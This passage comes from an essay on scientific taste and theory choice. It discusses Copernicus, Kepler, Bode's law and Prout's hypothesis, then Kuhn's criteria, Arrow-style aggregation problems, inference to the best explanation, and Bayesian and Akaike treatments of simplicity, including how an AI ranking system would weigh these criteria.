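If Janssen is right, the preference for Einstein's theory is less mysterious than Patel supposes, since one can state the reason for it in a paragraph. It is harder to say how many physicists at the time preferred it for that reason. Lorentz had his own argument, that an electromagnetic field must be a state of *something*, and Janssen thinks it is better than most historians allow. Poincaré understood the principle of relativity, but in 1909 he still attributed the contraction to forces. Nielsen guesses that Poincaré knew too much to give up the older picture. If so, expertise, which is supposed to be the source of scientific taste,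 may have hindered him.

### Ptolemy, Copernicus and Kepler

In the second century Ptolemy placed the Earth at rest and moved each planet on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travelled round a larger circle. In 1543 Copernicus had the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Tao told Nielsen that Copernicus's system was a lot simpler than Ptolemy's but much less accurate. Patel later told him that it was no more accurate and no simpler, because it needed more epicycles.

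Both attributed Ptolemy's accuracy to centuries of added complications. In *Two Mythological Arguments*, the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich calls the tale of epicycles piled on epicycles "complete nonsense". *Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus* describes how the best tables available in Copernicus's youth, which dated from 1273, still gave positions based on Ptolemy's theory.

The difference in accuracy also seems to have been small. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), Gingerich reports finding occasional cases where the old tables predicted better than the Copernican ones in the notebooks of Tycho Brahe, the Danish nobleman who made the best observations before the telescope. Gingerich was arguing against the historian Thomas Kuhn, who held that Ptolemy's predictions had become a scandal by Copernicus's time. Gingerich replied that, if so, they were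 nearly as much of a scandal after Copernicus. *Was There a Crisis before the Copernican Revolution?* reviews this disagreement.

Neither record is a clean test of the two arrangements. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* points out that astronomers made predictions from tables based on a theory, not directly from the theory itself, and this extra step could introduce errors. The observations were also poor. Kuhn writes in *Assimilation of Copernican Astronomy* that no planetary theory could have reconciled the data Copernicus used.

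Patel and Tao mean different things by simplicity. *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* quotes Copernicus's early count of 34 circles: seven for Mercury, five for Venus, three for the Earth, four for the Moon and five each for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. He needed many of the small circles because he rejected Ptolemy's equant, a device that let a planet move at a varying speed along its circle. In a 1574 lecture, Brahe called Copernicus a second Ptolemy and, as Blair (1990) reports, praised him for avoiding the equant's mathematical absurdity. Modern astronomers don't consider the equant absurd, because planets do change speed.

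Tao has in mind the layout of Copernicus's system. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but every two years or so it stops and moves westward for several weeks. In his system this happens because the Earth, on a faster inner orbit, overtakes Mars, much as a slower car seems to slide backwards when one passes it. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun because their orbits lie inside the Earth's. Ptolemy could reproduce both facts, but only by assuming separately for each planet that its circles moved in step with the Sun.

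Copernicus's layout also fixed the relative sizes of the orbits. Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the Sun. At that angle, the line of sight from the Earth just touches Venus's orbit, so the Earth, Venus and the Sun form a right-angled triangle, and the radius of Venus's orbit is sin 46° ≈ 0.72 of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Ptolemy's theory had no such triangle, so to get distances he needed the extra assumption that the planets' circles were packed together as tightly as possible.

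These are common-origin inferences again, and they attracted Copernicus long before anyone had good evidence that the Earth moved. Gingerich, in *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse*, quotes Galileo's admiration for the people who had accepted Copernicus's doctrine "despite the evidence of their senses", but there were few of them. The philosopher Michael Gardner describes how astronomers in this period were still shifting from treating planetary theories as convenient devices to treating them as literally true. An astronomer could calculate with Copernicus's circles without believing that the Earth moved.

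There were good reasons for not believing it. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Ancient critics had made this objection to Aristarchus, who put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC. If *p* is the angle of the shift in arcseconds (3,600ths of a degree), measured from a baseline equal to the distance between the Earth and the Sun, then

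distance of the star ≈ 206,265 ÷ *p*, in Earth–Sun distances

The naked eye can detect a shift of about 60 arcseconds at best in a star's position, so a Copernican had to suppose that every star was at least 3,400 times as far away as the Sun. Saturn, the most distant planet then known, is about ten times as far away as the Sun. Copernicans were right about the stars, but for a long time the main reason to suppose such distances was that they saved the theory. Astronomers first measured a star's parallax in 1838. It was about a third of an arcsecond, which meant the star was more than 600,000 times as far away as the Sun.

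Patel calls this a verification loop of 2,000 years. He is right that nobody needed to wait for it to end, but mainly because other evidence came sooner. In 1609 Kepler published his discovery that the planets move in ellipses, which made the Sun-centred system more accurate than Ptolemy's. Galileo then saw through a telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's, as it must if it circles the Sun. The phases refuted Ptolemy's arrangement but did not establish Copernicus's, because they also fit Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth.

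According to Norton, whether the Earth moves was still an open question in 1651, when the astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli listed 49 arguments for its motion and 77 against. One of his objections was that a spinning Earth should deflect moving objects sideways, which it does, but nobody had yet detected the effect. In 1674 Robert Hooke still wrote of the Copernican "hypothesis". Norton presumes that Newton's *Principia* ended the debate in 1687 by supplying a physics in which the Earth could move. Nielsen also finds Newton's physics persuasive, because its single theory of gravity covered the planets, the tides and the paths of thrown stones. So Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo accepted the Earth's motion well before the evidence was decisive, but astronomers as a group followed the evidence much more closely.

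### Kepler's solids and Bode's law

Kepler's taste had also led him to a theory that was wrong. He asked why there were exactly six planets. Six planets leave five gaps, and there are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron. In 1595 he had the idea that God had spaced the planets by nesting these solids between their spheres. He put the cube between Saturn and Jupiter, for example. A sphere drawn around a cube has √3 ≈ 1.73 times the radius of the sphere that just fits inside it, and Saturn's average distance from the Sun is about 1.84 times Jupiter's. The dodecahedron, which he put between Mars and the Earth, gives a ratio of 1.26, but the real ratio is 1.52.

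Kepler's theory, which used the Platonic solids to explain the spacing of the planets' orbits, was economical, explained something nobody else had, and showed a striking rough agreement with the data. Kepler thought it beautiful and went to work with Brahe to get better data to confirm it. Brahe released the data a little at a time, and Kepler eventually copied the rest without permission. According to Tao, Kepler then found that his theory was off by about 10 per cent. He could not fix it by adjusting the circles. Brahe's observations were about ten times as precise as any before them, and without that precision Kepler might have kept his theory.

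A decade after announcing that planets move in ellipses, Kepler announced another numerical law. If *T* is a planet's year in Earth years and *a* is its average distance from the Sun in Earth–Sun distances, then *T*² = *a*³. For Mars, *a* is 1.524, which gives a year of 1.88 Earth years, as observed. The law was correct, and Newton later derived it from gravity. Kepler published it in a book on the musical harmonies of the planets, in which the Earth's notes, mi-fa-mi, stood for misery and famine. His love of mathematical harmony led him to the solids, the music and the law, and he could reliably tell which was right only by checking them against observations. Tao adds that Kepler was lucky even with the law, because it rested on only six planets.

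Johann Bode, an eighteenth-century German astronomer, had less luck with the same kind of data. He promoted a rule that, in modern form, puts Mercury at 0.4 Earth–Sun distances from the Sun and each planet farther out at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, where *n* is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
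| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

The rule predicted a planet between Mars and Jupiter, where none was known. Then William Herschel discovered Uranus close to the next distance in the series, and twenty years later another astronomer found Ceres, the largest asteroid, in the gap between Mars and Jupiter. An astronomer who believed the rule in 1810 could cite a simple formula and two successful predictions, which is more than Copernicus could in 1543. But in 1846 astronomers found Neptune far from the distance the rule predicted, and Tao regards the whole pattern as a numerical fluke. Before then, critics could have objected that mechanics did not explain the rule, but mechanics had not explained Kepler's third law either until Newton derived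 it.

### Prout and the weight of chlorine

Evidence can also count against a largely sound idea for decades. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout noticed that many elements had atomic weights close to whole-number multiples of hydrogen's, and he proposed that all atoms were built out of hydrogen. The pattern is real. In modern units, 16 of the 20 lightest elements have weights within 0.1 of a whole number, while chance alone would put about four that close.

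Chlorine, however, had a measured atomic weight of about 35.5. Prout's followers first blamed impurities, but no chemical treatment removed the discrepancy. Some then suggested that the basic unit was half a hydrogen atom, which would allow 35.5. More careful measurement gave 35.46, so better data made the revised theory look worse. Patel told Nielsen this story as an example of a verification loop that is "actively hostile" to the correct theory.

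The answer came only in the early twentieth century, when physicists found that an element can have several isotopes, atoms that behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ in weight. About 76 per cent of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35, and the rest are close to 37:

0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 ≈ 35.5

Chemists had been weighing a mixture that no chemical reaction could separate. Prout was still not entirely right, because atomic nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons (the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen), and the weights of nuclei are not exact whole numbers. It was sensible for a chemist in 1860 to abandon his hypothesis in response to careful measurements. Those who kept it were explaining away a bad result, as a defender of Bode's law might have done after Neptune was discovered. Patel concludes that science should keep pursuing rival research programmes, since nobody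 in 1860 had a rule for telling a case like Prout's from one like Bode's.

### Which cases people remember

Patel chose his examples from famous episodes, and most episodes become famous because somebody turned out to be right. Suppose 1,000 scientists each defend an attractive idea against the evidence of their day, and 20 prove correct. If later writers retell 15 of the successes and 5 of the 980 failures, their readers will see a success rate of 75 per cent when the true rate was 2 per cent. Nielsen complained of the same selection bias in the stories physicists tell about anomalies such as the drift of the Pioneer probes.

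Specialist histories do record failures. In the 1920s the physicist Dayton Miller ran ether-wind experiments on Mount Wilson in California, on the theory that the Earth dragged the ether along with it at lower altitudes. He believed he had measured the wind. From the late 1940s Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle defended a cosmology based on the principle that the universe looks broadly the same at every place and time. They inferred from this elegant principle that new matter must continually appear as the universe expands. Norton recounts how cosmologists abandoned the theory after nobody had found independent support for the principle in several decades.

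Even the successes look different in hindsight. Norton remarks that the Copernican argument now seems convincing partly because modern readers tacitly add later evidence, whereas in 1543 it was "both adventurous and troublesome". To find out how often scientists judge well before the evidence is decisive, a historian would have to list choices without regard to their outcome, such as every hypothesis that chemists defended in print in 1820, and then count how many survived. A similar list for astronomy in Kepler's time would include both his elliptical orbits, which survived, and his model of the planetary spheres based on the Platonic solids, which did not.

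## The criteria scientists weigh and why no fixed rule combines them

Scientists can usually give reasons for preferring one theory to another. If they gave the same reasons and weighed them the same way in every dispute, an AI developer could turn those reasons into a scoring rule, and nobody would need taste to choose between theories.

The best-known list of such reasons comes from Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*. He named five features of a good theory:

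- Accuracy: what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- Scope: its consequences extend well beyond the facts it was designed to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relations among known ones.

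Kuhn thought most philosophers would accept the list, though he did not think it was complete. Critics had accused him of reducing theory choice to "mob psychology" because he had written that no proof could settle a dispute between an old theory and a new one. He answered that scientists share these criteria and therefore have good reasons for their choices, but the reasons leave two gaps.

Scientists can interpret the same criterion differently. If simplicity means how much calculation it takes to predict a planet's position, Copernicus's system and Ptolemy's were about equal. If it means how many circles it takes to explain roughly why planets sometimes move backwards, Copernicus needed one per planet and Ptolemy two. Kuhn thought the first meaning came more naturally to professional astronomers, who spent their time calculating, but the second persuaded Kepler and Galileo. Even accuracy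 can be ambiguous, and chemists choosing between two theories of burning had to decide which facts mattered more. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the phlogiston theory had hardly attempted. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals are more alike than the ores they come from, and the oxygen theory did not.

The other gap is that scientists can give the criteria different weights. Consistency clearly favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time, which also explained how stones fall and how water pumps work, required a stationary Earth. Two astronomers could agree on every strength and weakness of both systems and still disagree about which was better if one cared more about consistency and the other about simplicity. The first would have been relying on physics that later turned out to be wrong.

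Okasha (2011) argues in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that the problem of ambiguity reduces to the problem of weights. For example, we can split simplicity into how easy a theory makes calculation and how few circles it uses, which are each clear enough, and then ask how much each should count.

### Duhem's good sense

Duhem did not expect a rule to settle such questions. His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had long defended the theory that light consists of projectiles but gave it up after Foucault measured the speed of light in water. Biot could have changed some other assumption instead, but Duhem thought holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense. He also thought good sense has a moral side, because a physicist needs to judge impartially, without vanity about his own theory or hostility to a rival's.

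Philosophers disagree about whether good sense justifies a scientist's choice of theory. David Stump reads Duhem as holding that a choice is well founded if the scientist who makes it has the right intellectual and moral virtues, much as a verdict gains authority from a fair judge. Milena Ivanova objects that Duhem used good sense to explain in retrospect how physicists had arrived at theories that later made successful predictions, not as a reason to believe those theories. Abrol Fairweather takes a position between the two, arguing that good sense is essential to choosing theories but that Stump's reading needs qualifying. Ivanova and Paternotte (2013), in *Theory Choice, Good Sense and Social Consensus*, propose instead that good sense helps a scientific community reach agreement.

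If people can recognise good sense only by its later success, as Ivanova argues, it cannot guide their choice beforehand. Stump's version of good sense avoids this problem, since others can check before the outcome is known whether a scientist is impartial. But impartial scientists can still disagree, because impartiality rules out some bad reasons for a choice without settling how to weigh the good ones.

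### Criteria as voters

Perhaps a formula could do better. Okasha noticed that combining criteria resembles combining votes. Each criterion ranks the competing theories, as a voter ranks candidates, and the scientist wants an overall ranking. Suppose three theories compare as follows.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

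Majority rule, a seemingly natural way to combine the criteria, can fail to identify a best theory. Suppose theory A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Whichever theory the scientist picks, another beats it on two of the three criteria.

The scientist could instead award two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Each theory then gets three points. Suppose someone improves C so that it overtakes B on accuracy but stays behind A. The totals become three for A, two for B and four for C. A now ranks above B, although the two compare with each other exactly as before.

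In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. Applied to science, his theorem concerns rules that turn rankings of three or more theories into an overall ranking. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

1. It gives an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
2. If one theory is better than another on every criterion, it comes out higher overall.
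3. The order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on any third theory.
4. No single criterion always gets its way.

Majority rule fails the first condition because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, and the points system fails the third. Okasha stresses the contrast with Kuhn, who thought there were many acceptable rules and no way to single out the right one, whereas Arrow's theorem suggests there are no acceptable rules.

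One way to avoid this problem is to compare only two theories at a time, and most of Kuhn's historical examples have just two. But ordinary research often involves more. For example, if two quantities rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both.

A strict empiricist might instead reject the fourth condition, let accuracy decide every case in which theories differ on it, and use the other criteria only to break ties. This rule meets the remaining conditions, but it works badly with real data, which contain errors. A complicated enough curve can pass through every point, errors included, and then predict the next point worse than a simpler curve that misses some of them. Morreau (2013) notes in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* that someone who cares only about long-run accuracy still has to balance fit against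 simplicity.

### Scores and grades instead of rankings

Okasha's preferred way around Arrow's result draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that Arrow's voters supply very little information. A ranking shows that theory A is simpler than theory B, but not how much simpler. Sen showed that acceptable rules become possible if voters supply scores that can be compared from one voter to another. Scores that can't be compared this way generally don't help. For theory choice, scientists would need to be able to make statements such as "this theory has 10 per cent less scope but is 15 per cent more accurate".

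Bayes' theorem is one fixed rule for combining criteria. It scores each hypothesis by multiplying the hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. Suppose H₁ has a prior of 0.6 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.1, while H₂ has a prior of 0.3. H₁ scores 0.06, so H₂ scores higher if it gives the evidence a probability above 0.2.

- If H₂ gives the evidence a probability of 0.3, the scores are 0.06 for H₁ and 0.09 for H₂, so H₂ wins.
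- If H₂ gives the evidence a probability of 0.15, the scores are 0.06 for H₁ and 0.045 for H₂, so H₁ wins.

In both cases H₁ ranks first on prior probability and H₂ ranks first on fit with the evidence, so a rule that used only the rankings would give the same result in both.

Stegenga (2015) replies in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that such scores are seldom available. A statistician can count the adjustable numbers in a formula, but biologists in the 1940s, deciding whether genes are made of protein or DNA, had nothing similar to count. Fruitfulness is even harder to score. Lavoisier's oxygen theory was more fruitful than the phlogiston theory, but it makes little sense to ask whether the gap was bigger than the one between a medieval theory of motion and an ancient one. Okasha had already granted that fruitfulness may allow only rankings, so the two mainly disagree about how much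 of science this escape applies to.

Morreau disputes the comparison with voting itself. Voters could have had different preferences, but which of two theories is simpler could not have been different. A rule for choosing theories therefore doesn't have to handle every imaginable set of rankings, even though Arrow's first condition requires it to. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, counting ties, so two criteria give more than two billion combinations of rankings. In a small model Morreau built with seven theories, at most 511 combinations could arise.

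Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts that he had overlooked this, but points out that Arrow's result can still hold when many combinations of rankings are impossible. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for the case of two criteria, only one of which has a fixed ranking. If neither criterion allows ties, an acceptable rule exists, but among any three theories, a single criterion alone decides the order of at least one pair. Morreau also proved a related theorem that limits the choice of rule in his model. Morreau's objection therefore defeats the direct use of Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't show that scientists escape every similar result.

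A newer proposal, Boyer-Kassem's *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (2026), needs less information than Sen's. Scientists grade each theory on each criterion, using a common scale such as Excellent to Bad. Boyer-Kassem imagines an astronomer around 1600 who gives the following grades.

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

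His preferred rule, Majority Judgment, first compares the middle grades, which here are both Good, and then the grades on either side. Ptolemy's are Good and Fair, while Copernicus's are Very Good and Bad. Copernicus's upper grade is better but his lower grade is worse, so the theory whose grades are closer together wins, which is Ptolemy's. But if the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Ptolemy has two Goods and two Fairs, while Copernicus has two Very Goods, a Good and a Bad. Copernicus then wins because his middle grades are higher.

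Boyer-Kassem shows that infinitely many rules for combining grades satisfy conditions much like Arrow's, but that only Majority Judgment also satisfies a condition that limits the damage from a mistaken grade. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* doubts that finer information solves the problem, because scientists would have to make implausibly fine distinctions between theories. An astronomer seems able to use five grades, but would have to be confident that a Good for accuracy is worth the same as a Good for simplicity. Even if the grades are sound, Majority Judgment does not supply the weights, and in this example the weights decide the winner. As Okasha had predicted, escaping Arrow's problem therefore leads back to Kuhn's problem of how to weigh the criteria.

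### Lovely and likely explanations

Many scientists would say that they look for the best explanation of the evidence and believe it, rather than adding up criteria. This rule is called inference to the best explanation, and van Fraassen worried that all the available explanations may be bad. The philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out in his book *Inference to the Best Explanation* that "best" is also ambiguous. It can mean the *likeliest* explanation, which the evidence makes most probable, or the *loveliest*, which would give the most understanding if it were true.

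How likely an explanation is can differ from how lovely it is, meaning how much it would explain if true. Opium very likely puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, but this explains almost nothing. Some conspiracy theories would explain a great deal if true, but they are unlikely. Newton's mechanics is still as lovely an explanation of the planets' motions as it was in 1700, though later evidence has made it much less likely.

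If "best" means most likely, the rule is uninformative, because scientists already know to believe the most probable explanation. Lipton therefore defended the more interesting claim that scientists use loveliness to find out what is likely. His main example was Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s. Roughly 10 per cent of the mothers in one maternity clinic were dying, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 4 per cent in the clinic next door. Unhealthy air over the city might have explained the deaths, but not the difference between the clinics. Semmelweis eventually realised that medical students came to the first clinic straight from dissecting corpses, while midwives staffed the second. He had the students disinfect their hands, and deaths in the first clinic fell sharply.

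Lipton named two objections to treating an explanation's loveliness as a guide to its truth. "Hungerford's objection", named after the novelist who wrote that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, is that loveliness varies too much from person to person to be a guide. The Semmelweis case partly answers this, because whether a hypothesis accounts for the difference between two clinics does not depend on who judges it. This answer is less convincing for grand theories, where people disagree about what needs explaining. Lorentz, for example, wanted to know what an electromagnetic field was a state of, which Einstein's theory did not explain. "Voltaire's objection", named after the writer who satirized the idea that this is the best of all possible worlds, is that nobody has shown why our world should be one where lovely explanations tend to be true.

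### Reasons to use a theory and reasons to believe it

Van Fraassen answers Voltaire's objection by giving up the claim, since he treats the virtues as only practical reasons for using a theory. Scope gives him his clearest argument. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The probability that Newton's law holds for both the planets and the tides cannot be higher than the probability that it holds for the planets. A theory that covers more has more ways to be wrong, so broader scope cannot by itself make it more probable.

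The arithmetic is right, but it applies only when one theory includes all of the other's claims, and most rival theories contradict each other. A theory with broader scope can also be tested in more ways. If Newton's law has passed tests on the planets and the tides, it has more evidence for it than a rival that covers only the planets.

Realists, who think that successful science gives reason to believe in unobservable things, reply that the virtues are signs of truth. In *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, Sankey argues that scientific norms are objective because they reliably lead to truth. He acknowledges that scientists still need judgement to decide which norms apply and how much each matters. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton objects even to calling the criteria "values", since people can legitimately hold opposite values and the word suggests that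 scientists choose their criteria as they please. But if simplicity indicates truth in some field, a scientist who ignores it there is making a mistake.

It would be circular to defend this view by saying that the simplest explanation of science's success is that simplicity indicates truth. A better realist argument concerns prediction. Van Fraassen lets scientists trust a theory about observable facts, including those nobody has observed yet. Anyone who sees the three points on the curve *y* = *x*² and expects 9 at *x* = 3 has already relied on simplicity or on background knowledge. If simplicity is a purely practical virtue, it gives no more reason to believe the prediction than to believe the theory. Van Fraassen can answer that such beliefs are rationally permitted but not required. That answer is consistent, but it gives him little basis for objecting to someone who expects 15.

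Tulodziecki takes a third position, that a virtue can help scientists gain knowledge without being a sign of truth. Whether it does depends on the questions they are trying to answer and on the rival theories available, so one has to study each episode separately. This position fits fruitfulness well, because a theory that suggests many new experiments is worth pursuing even if they end up refuting it.

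### Explanations that are hard to vary

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch proposes a single test in place of the list: a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one cannot change its details without spoiling its account of the facts. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A storyteller could change the goddess, the daughter or the reason for the grief, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half of the year. This explanation fails without the tilt, and the tilt also requires the seasons in Australia to be the reverse of those in Greece.

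The test identifies something wrong with the myth that has nothing to do with fit, since the myth fits the Greek winter perfectly. Its main difficulty is that Deutsch gives no way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary, and the answer can depend on how one states the explanation. Newton's law makes gravity weaken with the square of the distance. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested replacing the exponent 2 with 2.00000016 to account for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. If the exponent is 2 + *d*, with *d* very small, the orbit turns by about 180° × *d* each time the planet goes round:

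180° × 0.00000016 ≈ 0.0000288° ≈ 0.104 arcseconds

Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the shift per orbit adds up to 43 arcseconds, the size of the discrepancy. Hall therefore found Newton's law easy to vary. But a physicist who pictures gravity as spreading over a sphere, whose area grows with the square of the distance, has a reason to expect an exponent of exactly 2 and will find the law hard to vary. The Moon's motion later ruled out Hall's exponent. Newton's law, with its exponent of exactly 2, was also false, so a law can be hard to vary without being true.

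The test also depends on who applies it, because an explanation may seem hard to vary only until somebody thinks of a better variant. A language model could try thousands of variations, which would make the test depend less on one person's imagination, but someone would still have to decide which variations left the explanation intact.

### Setting the weights in a machine

A developer can still build a system that ranks theories. They can choose weights for the five criteria, or train a preference model on experts' choices so that it learns weights nobody has written down. In either case, it is an open question whose weights the system should use.

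Asking many experts does not avoid this question. If their majority choices between pairs of theories form a cycle, as in the example of A, B and C, a preference model that gives each theory a single score cannot reproduce them, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must also score higher than C. Training will produce a compromise that the experts never agreed to. The result can also depend on the order in which a developer combines judgements. Boyer-Kassem gives an example in which three scientists grade two theories on three criteria. The first theory wins if one works out each scientist's overall grade and then combines the scientists, but the second wins if one takes the same grades, works out the community's grade on each criterion and then combines the criteria.

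A model trained on scientists' past judgements would also learn how much weight they commonly gave each criterion at the time. A model trained on the opinions of astronomers in 1560 would probably have put consistency with accepted physics first and advised against believing that the Earth moves. That advice would have been reasonable for most people on the evidence available then, but bad for astronomy if everyone had followed it.

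Kuhn thought it was useful for scientists to weigh the criteria differently, because a few then take up a new theory early while the rest develop the old one, which spreads the risk. Most new theories fail, so a rule that sent every scientist to each new one would waste most of their effort. But if a rule made them all wait for better evidence, nobody would produce that evidence. Kuhn wrote that Kepler would never have improved Copernicus's system if nobody had preferred it for reasons other than accuracy.

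If thousands of laboratories took advice from one model, they would all weigh the criteria in the same way. Developers could instead offer several models that weigh the criteria differently, but they would have to decide how unusual a weighting can be before its recommendations are no longer worth a laboratory's time.

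## How far simplicity can be computed

For one pair of criteria, accuracy and simplicity, a developer may not have to set the weights by hand. Statisticians have derived formulas for how much accuracy is worth giving up for a simpler hypothesis. But the formulas have different justifications and can lead to different choices of hypothesis from the same data.

### What flexibility costs

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and writes down the sequence of heads and tails. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. A more flexible one is that it lands heads with some unknown probability *p*, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The flexible hypothesis can always fit at least as well as the fair coin, because one can choose the value of *p* that best fits the sequence.

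A Bayesian compares the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the sequence. The fair coin gives every sequence of ten tosses a probability of (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1/1024. Under the flexible hypothesis, the probability of a sequence with *h* heads depends on *p*, so one has to average over all the values that *p* might have had:

∫₀¹ *p*<sup>h</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>10−h</sup> d*p* = *h*! × (10 − *h*)! ÷ 11!

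Here *h*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *h*.

| Heads | Fair coin | Unknown bias, best value of *p* | Unknown bias, averaged | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | 2.7 to 1 for the fair coin |
| 9 | 1/1024 | about 1/26 | 1/110 | 9.3 to 1 for unknown bias |

The penalty for flexibility comes from the averaging. With five heads, the best value of *p* is 1/2, which fits exactly as well as the fair coin. But the flexible hypothesis also allows values such as 0.1 and 0.9, which make five heads very unlikely and pull the average down. With nine heads, the best value of *p* beats the fair coin by about 40 to 1, and averaging cuts this to 9.3 to 1.

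One can also count heads and ignore their order. The flexible hypothesis gives each total from 0 to 10 the same probability, 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The fair coin gives about 25 per cent to a total of five and 1 per cent to a total of nine. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a hypothesis that spreads them evenly over every total cannot give any one total a high probability.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, gives a useful approximation for a hypothesis with one adjustable number:

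probability of the data ≈ best fit × (range of values that still fit ÷ range allowed beforehand)

He calls the term in brackets the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. One of his examples is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. Most people would say the rule is "add 4", but a cubic formula with fractions in it also produces these numbers, and it predicts −19.9 next. MacKay doesn't assume that the world is simple. He gives the two types of rule equal prior probabilities and still finds that the data favour adding a whole number by about forty million to one, because the cubic type has three fractions to set and very few settings produce the sequence.

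The same reasoning penalises coincidences. In Ptolemy's system, one circle for each planet happened to have the same period as the Sun. If each of five planets could have had any of 100 distinguishable periods, the penalty for five matches is a factor of 100⁵, or ten billion. This factor measures the advantage that Copernicus's layout had despite its many circles. A follower of Ptolemy could answer that a single law of the heavens made all five periods match the Sun's. That would remove most of the penalty, but the dispute would then be about how probable such a law was in the first place.

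The size of the penalty also depends on the range allowed beforehand. Suppose the unknown bias had to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Five heads would then favour the fair coin by only 1.07 to 1, and nine heads would favour unknown bias by only 1.4 to 1. Experience with coins suggests a sensible range, but a physicist proposing a new constant of nature may have no such experience. MacKay answers that nobody can infer anything without assumptions, and that their details usually matter less as data accumulate.

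### Accuracy on new data

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober drew attention to another justification for simplicity, which the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike had worked out in 1973. Because a hypothesis with many adjustable numbers fits some of the errors in the measurements, it looks better on the old data than it turns out to be on new data. Akaike proved that, in large samples and under fairly general conditions, the exaggeration averages about one unit of log-likelihood for each adjustable number. Subtracting it gives

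estimated accuracy on new data = (log *L* − *k*) ÷ *N*

where *L* is the probability that the best-fitting version of the hypothesis gives to the data, *k* is the number of adjustable numbers and *N* is the number of observations. Statisticians usually write the same criterion as AIC = 2*k* − 2 log *L*, where lower is better.

For the coin, *k* is 0 if the coin is fair and 1 if the bias is unknown. With five heads, log *L* − *k* is −6.9 for the fair coin and −7.9 for unknown bias. With nine heads, the figures are −6.9 and −4.3. So Akaike's criterion agrees with the Bayesian calculation in both cases.

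The two methods disagree if the coin lands heads 530 times in 1,000 tosses. Setting *p* to 0.53 raises log *L* by 1.8, more than the penalty of 1, so Akaike's criterion favours unknown bias. The Bayesian calculation favours the fair coin by about 4 to 1. Both calculations are correct, but Akaike's criterion estimates whether 0.53 or 0.5 will predict further tosses better, while the Bayesian calculation compares how probable the hypotheses are. Someone choosing between the formulas therefore has to decide whether they want a theory to use or to believe, which is van Fraassen's distinction again.

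Forster and Sober's approach partly answers Voltaire's objection. It explains why simpler theories often predict better, and it doesn't have to assume that nature is simple, because the advantage comes from the errors in the data. But Akaike's result covers only new data of the same kind, such as more tosses of the same coin. It doesn't show that the advantage extends to a different sort of experiment, and scientists often want a theory that can predict the results of those.

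One can also cheat by fixing the adjustable number after seeing the data. After nine heads, someone could propose that the bias is exactly 0.9. This hypothesis has nothing left to adjust, so *k* is 0, and its score of −3.3 beats both of the others. The same trick can turn any elaborate curve into a theory with no adjustable numbers. Forster and Sober recognised this difficulty, which philosophers call the sub-family problem. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* argues that weighing fit against simplicity works only for models that one has some positive reason to consider apart from the current data. That rules out the hypothesis of 0.9, unless, say, a known forger makes coins with that bias. It also means that somebody must judge which models deserve consideration before applying the formula.

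### Simplicity as a short description

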